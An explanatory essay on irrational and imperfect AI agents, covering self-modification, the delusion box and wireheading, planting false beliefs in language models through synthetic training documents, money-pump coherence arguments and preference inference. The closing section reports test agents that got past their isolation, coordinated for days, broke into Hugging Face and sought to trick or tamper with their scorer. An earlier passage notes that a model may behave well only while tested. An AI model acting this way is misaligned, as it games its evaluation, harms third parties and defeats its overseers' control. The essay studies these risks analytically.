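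### Small errors that grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if a realistic agent is slightly flawed. They considered an agent that at the start may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one. After it has had the chance to rewrite itself at every step, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

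$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting, and the second is everything the agent could have gained. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the start, so the agent can accept a very large loss later without exceeding its small error now. If γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10. If ε is also 0.01, the largest possible losses are as follows.

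| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

An agent within a thousandth of perfection could thus install a successor that becomes useless after 66 steps, because by its own calculation it would lose almost nothing. If it could not rewrite itself, an agent with the same flaw would never lose more than 0.01. The less an agent discounts the future, the more slowly it can deteriorate. With γ at 0.99 and the same error of a thousandth of the maximum, losing everything would take about 690 steps.

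Other imperfections are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too steep a discount rate. The most these agents can lose does not grow over time. If γ is 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, and one whose probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 can lose at most about 1.65. Such an agent always does what is best according to its nearly correct view of the world, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse.

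These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. The danger also depends on what people want from the agent. If people care as little about the distant future as the agent does, they have lost only 0.01. But designers often use discounting because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and those designers would care very much about step 67.

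### The delusion box

An agent can also tamper with its observations rather than its program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its inputs just before they reach it, and asked which of four ideal agents would use it.

- A reward-seeking agent would. Its reward arrives as part of its observations, so it can set the reward to the maximum for ever.
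- A goal-seeking agent would too, if its designers defined the goal in terms of observations. It can show itself that it has succeeded, as long as this is quicker than really succeeding.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent would not make a habit of it. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and observations that it made up itself can't help it do this.

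The reward-seeker does not even need to be sure that the box exists. Let p be its credence that it does, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it expects at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most pr + (1 − p), which allows for a perfect reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

so an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is about two-thirds sure that there is one.

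"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for what the reward-seeker does, because the agent has to falsify only its reward. It can leave its other observations intact, so it may know exactly what is happening. Its beliefs fit the evidence and its actions serve its aim, so it is rational in both the theoretical and the practical sense, though useless to the people who built it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace all their observations, which blinds them to their real surroundings. Ring and Orseau think this blindness is closer to human drug use.

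Blindness becomes a serious danger if something in the environment can destroy the agent or change its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeker then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The other two box users have to choose between watching for threats and receiving their false observations. Most of these claims rest on informal arguments rather than full proofs.

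Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI system. Such an agent would avoid the delusion box, but a company that needs parcels delivered would have little use for an agent that cares only about learning. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't solve the problem either, because they proved that it would keep its utility function but not that it would leave its inputs alone.

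Another remedy is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A delivery robot would then value parcels that it believes have reached their owners, and would gain nothing by showing itself a false picture of an empty van. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem, but points out that it requires an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But an inaccurate model would be dangerous with any other kind of utility function too.

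### Training a model to believe something false

Current language models do not choose their own training, so a change in their beliefs is more likely to come from developers. Safety researchers sometimes install false beliefs in a model to study how it would act if it held them. They generate many documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe an invented situation, and train the model to predict the text. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues investigated how deeply models hold beliefs acquired this way.

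Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured what happens to the rest of the model. In their main experiment, they used documents written to give a model one of four habits, such as promoting itself or showing concern for animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented companies and other things that do not exist. The researchers then had the model complete sentences about whether something was real or fictional. Some sentences were about things in the documents, while others were about real things, well-known fiction, or made-up names that the documents never mentioned.

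They compared two methods. The usual one trains the finished model directly on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, trains an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to follow instructions, and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, and its first and last rows are averages over the four habits.

| | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
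|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that invented things in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Average probability of choosing the preferred of two items | 83% | 67% | 72% |

Both methods installed the belief, but direct training also badly damaged unrelated beliefs, which Nutter and colleagues call "reality drift". Some of these numbers might only mean that the model became more willing to answer "real", so they also looked for signs of truth and falsehood inside the network. These signs distinguished real from made-up things less clearly after training, mainly because real things looked less real. The two measurements differ on which beliefs changed, but both suggest that the model had partly lost the distinction between real and made-up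 things.

The last row uses the same kind of fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues, based on the model's choices between pairs drawn from 500 items. Nutter and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of coherence, but it might also mean that the model's preferences between the items became weaker, which would not be irrational. The larger Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern more strongly. Its average fell from 92 to 71 per cent with direct training but only to 87 per cent with grafting, though the grafted model also showed the intended habits much less.

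The researchers made a fairer comparison using five false factual claims, because they could stop direct training when it had installed the claims about as firmly as grafting did. At that point, the directly trained Qwen model chose its preferred item 67 per cent of the time and the grafted model 80 per cent. So most of the damage came from how the researchers installed the belief, not from the belief itself.

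Accepting an installed falsehood is not necessarily irrational. A person who had read thousands of consistent reports about a company would be reasonable to believe that it existed, and the model's error may be reasonable in the same way. But nothing in the documents suggested that Harry Potter was real, so if the model has beliefs, its belief that he was real doesn't fit its evidence.

The order of training seems to matter a lot. Nutter and colleagues also put the documents into an early stage of one model's training and then taught it to follow instructions. This model gave the invented things a 94 to 95 per cent probability of being real, compared with 53 per cent for a model that had not seen the documents. But it rated unrelated made-up names only 5 points higher than the other model did, and its preferences were almost as definite. The experiment tested only one habit and used far less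 later training than a commercial model receives, and both models' preferences were weak to begin with. If the result holds for commercial models, developers could not rely on coherence tests to find a false belief that a model acquired early, and would have to check the belief against the facts.

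## How would an irrational or non-inductive machine behave?

A machine with one firmly held false belief may behave calmly and consistently, so a coherence test can miss the error. Machines with other failures of rationality, or that reasoned against induction, would behave differently, but an observer can seldom tell from a single action which kind of machine it is.

A delivery robot might take a long road on a dry morning even though a bridge would save it half an hour. Its choice has at least five possible explanations.

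- Its preferences are inconsistent. It prefers the road to the bridge, the bridge to a tunnel and the tunnel to the road, and today the tunnel is closed.
- Its choices vary from run to run, and this time it happened to pick the road.
- It wrongly believes that the bridge is flooded.
- It is counter-inductive, and the bridge has been dry for so long that it now expects a flood.
- It is rational and has thought of something nobody told it about, such as that a new rattle means a cracked support.

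Someone could tell most of these apart by putting the robot in the same situation again and by giving it more evidence.

| Explanation | Same morning again | After data on 100 safe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent preferences | Road, as long as the tunnel stays closed | No change |
| Variation between runs | Sometimes the bridge | Still varies |
| False belief | Road | Bridge, unless its prior is dogmatic |
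| Counter-induction | Road | Road, with more confidence |
| New hypothesis | Road | Depends on what the hypothesis predicts |

Only the counter-inductive robot rates the bridge as less safe because of the safe crossings. In a world where patterns persist, its forecasts get worse with experience, whereas those of most learners improve.

The robot with the new hypothesis is the easiest to misjudge. It may look as stubborn as a robot with a dogmatic prior, because a cracked bridge can hold for a long time and a hundred safe crossings need not change the robot's belief. But people can check its hypothesis in other ways. If an engineer inspects the support and finds no crack, a rational robot will go back to using the bridge.

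### Paying to go round in a circle

Inconsistent preferences can cost a machine money even when it knows all the relevant facts. For example, a leasing program might pick the larger of two vans unless the larger one burns over 3 litres more fuel per 100 kilometres. Van A is large and burns 12 litres, B is medium-sized and burns 10, and C is small and burns 8. The program prefers A to B and B to C, because the larger van burns only 2 litres more each time, but it prefers C to A, because A burns 4 litres more than C.

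The program starts with A and will pay 1 for any swap to a van it prefers. A dealer offers it three swaps in turn.

| Swap | Van held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The program has paid 3 for the van it started with, and the dealer can begin again.

A program that knows all three offers in advance can do better. It can work out that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A after paying 3. It would rather have C after paying 1, so it stops after the first swap.

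However, *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a series of offers that exploits even a program that looks ahead. The dealer first offers to leave the program alone with van A for a payment of 1. If it refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. The program reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would accept C because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. Its choice now is between getting B for free and paying 1 to keep A, and it pays because it prefers A to B. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it cannot rely on itself to refuse the last two. Gustafsson objects to the circular preferences rather than the payment, which is sensible for an agent that has them.

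### Do such losses make machines rational?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences are consistent with maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
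- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities like the leasing program's only by maximising expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Highly capable machines will presumably not waste resources, so on this view we should expect them to behave as expected-utility maximisers.

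*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) replies that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and Dutch book arguments concern credences rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern self-defeating strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

The main way an agent could fail to maximise expected utility is by having incomplete preferences. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it had been indifferent between the two, it would now prefer the egg with the dollar. It doesn't, so its preferences are incomplete.

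A dealer might try to exploit this by offering the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, but it loses a dollar if it makes both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It can then take the album and refuse the egg alone without going against any of its preferences. The rule is less useful to the leasing program, which would have to act against its preference for A over B when the dealer offered A back.

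Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, whereas Thornley's rule depends on what the agent has already passed up. Gustafsson defends the assumption as part of a theory of rationality, but the dispute over AI is about what machines will actually do, and a programmer could easily make a machine keep a list of the options it has rejected. So Thornley seems to be right about completeness.

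The case against circular preferences is stronger. A commenter on Thornley's essay proved that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, its preferences cannot be circular. As the commenter acknowledged, the proof assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for everything. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it shows only that the agent must avoid circular preferences, not that it must maximise expected utility. Continuity is also hard to defend by appeal to guaranteed losses. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and the same to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss.

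Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that capable machines need to be immune to money pumps. To use a money pump, an exploiter has to know the machine's preferences and have the right goods to offer. The exploiter could often lie to the machine or threaten it instead, and coherent preferences don't protect against that. Immunity also takes computing power and development work that could have made the machine better at its job.

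Company boards seem to manage without consistent preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards decide by majority vote, and their companies survive in competitive markets.

Bales adds that we can't predict what a machine will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may want different things at different times. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* answers that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not on whether an observer can invent some that fit, so an agent whose preferences really are circular still faces pressure to remove the circle.

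Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that exploitation will push machines towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations that they often meet and where losses are likely. More capable language models have fewer cycles in their preferences, which fits this view, though nobody has shown that exploitation caused the difference. If Bales is right, a capable machine's remaining inconsistencies would mostly show up in unusual choices, where they have done it little harm so far.

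### Predicting an irrational machine

People often use each other's goals to predict what they will do. If an observer knows that a robot wants to deliver parcels quickly and that the bridge is open, she can predict that it will cross, even on its first day in a new town. She assumes that the robot acts on its goals and beliefs. The less rational the robot is, the less its goals help her predict what it will do.

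The observer may still be able to predict the machine from records of its behavior. The leasing program has no consistent ranking of vans, but a dealer who has watched it for a week knows which swaps it will accept. A counter-inductive forecaster is as predictable as an inductive one to anyone who knows its rule. If a robot picks its route at random and crossed the bridge on 70 of the last 100 days, the observer can expect about seven crossings in the next ten days, though she cannot tell on which days. But these forecasts rely on induction, so they are least reliable when the robot meets a situation unlike any in the records, which is when knowing a rational agent's goal is most useful.

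Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that research on recognising and dealing with irrational agents is still limited. Methods for modelling an opponent often require some prior knowledge of it. Researchers have mostly studied how to respond in contests, and their methods may not suit someone who wants to cooperate with the machine.

### What does an irrational machine want?

It can be impossible to work out what an agent wants, even for an observer who can predict everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two things: a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the agent wants each result, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then

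$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

In the simplest case, a robot has two routes. The table gives the rewards for each under R and under its negative.

| Route | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | −5 |
| Road | 3 | −3 |

A perfect maximiser of R takes the bridge because 5 is more than 3. A perfect minimiser of −R also takes it, because −5 is less than −3. The two act identically in every other situation too, although the first wants fast deliveries and is perfectly rational, while the second dislikes them and always does the worst thing for itself. A third possibility is that the robot wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

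One might hope to choose between these by picking the simplest. But two minus signs barely lengthen a description, so the first two are about equally simple. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the habit explanation is actually simpler than the true one. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (As with "grue", this depends on the language, which here has to be one that can express basic operations briefly.)

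The difference matters when someone tries to fix the robot's reasoning. If an engineer made the self-defeating robot rational without changing what it wants, it would start taking the slow road. The difference also matters for a machine that tries to help people by inferring their wishes from their behaviour, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's concern. If the machine assumes nothing about how rational people are, then whatever it does, their behaviour fits some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

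A common way to infer an agent's preferences from imperfect choices is to assume that it usually picks what it prefers and sometimes errs at random. This works for a robot whose choices vary from run to run. If it takes a bridge on 70 of 100 days and a longer road on the rest, an observer can infer that it probably prefers the bridge. The assumption fails for a robot that wrongly believes the bridge is flooded. That robot takes the road every day, and each day the observer becomes more confident that it prefers the longer route.

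People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions about wants and mistakes that do not come from observing behaviour. Those assumptions may not suit a machine. But developers have evidence about a machine that the theorem does not cover, such as how they trained it and what happens inside its network. Asking the machine what it wants is not enough by itself, because its answer is also behaviour.

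### Is an erratic machine safer?

A machine that consistently pursues a wrong goal can combine many steps to reach it, which an erratic machine usually can't. If a harmful plan needs 20 correct steps in a row, and an erratic machine has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the plan is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

This is a good reason to think a single erratic machine is less likely to carry out an elaborate attack. But if a company runs 1,000 independent copies that all attempt the plan, about 120 of them will complete it.

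Many accidents also need only one bad step, such as deleting a database. Suppose a robot does something dangerous at random, once in 10,000 trips on average. A tester who watches 1,000 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> is about 0.90. Yet a fleet of 1,000 such robots, each making 100 trips a day, would do the dangerous thing about ten times a day. If the robot did it whenever a certain situation arose, a tester who recreated that situation once would find the fault.

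The consistent robot is still more worrying in one respect, because it may behave well until a test is over if it understands that it is being tested, and it may look for another route to its goal if people block one. Erratic systems are less likely to carry a harmful plan through, but they are not safer in general, because their failures, which Hägele and colleagues compared to industrial accidents, are harder to reproduce and can do just as much damage.

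An inconsistent agent can still be powerful. Bales notes that a democracy's preferences can form a cycle as one government replaces another, yet democracies can still fight wars. An irrational machine may also be harder to control, because threats and rewards work only on an agent that takes them into account. The robber's threats in Parfit's story fail for this reason.

### The attack on Hugging Face

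An incident in July 2026 provides a check on these arguments. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

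About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

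This behaviour looks purposeful rather than erratic. The agents kept up their joint projects for days and divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is not clearly akrasia, because an agent can recognise that an action is outside its assigned tasks without judging that it would be better not to do it.

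The agents were, however, acting on a false belief. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Their belief came from a published description of the test, so it looks more like an honest error than an irrational one. Given that belief and the aim of passing, breaking in to learn about the scorer made some sense.

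METR's conclusions about motive depend partly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and the investigators had to sort through the transcripts using AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident also can't show whether purposeful failures are more common than erratic ones, because coordinated attacks are more likely to be investigated than one-off blunders. But it is strong evidence that the AI agents of 2026 were consistent enough to pursue a harmful plan together for several days. This took only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.
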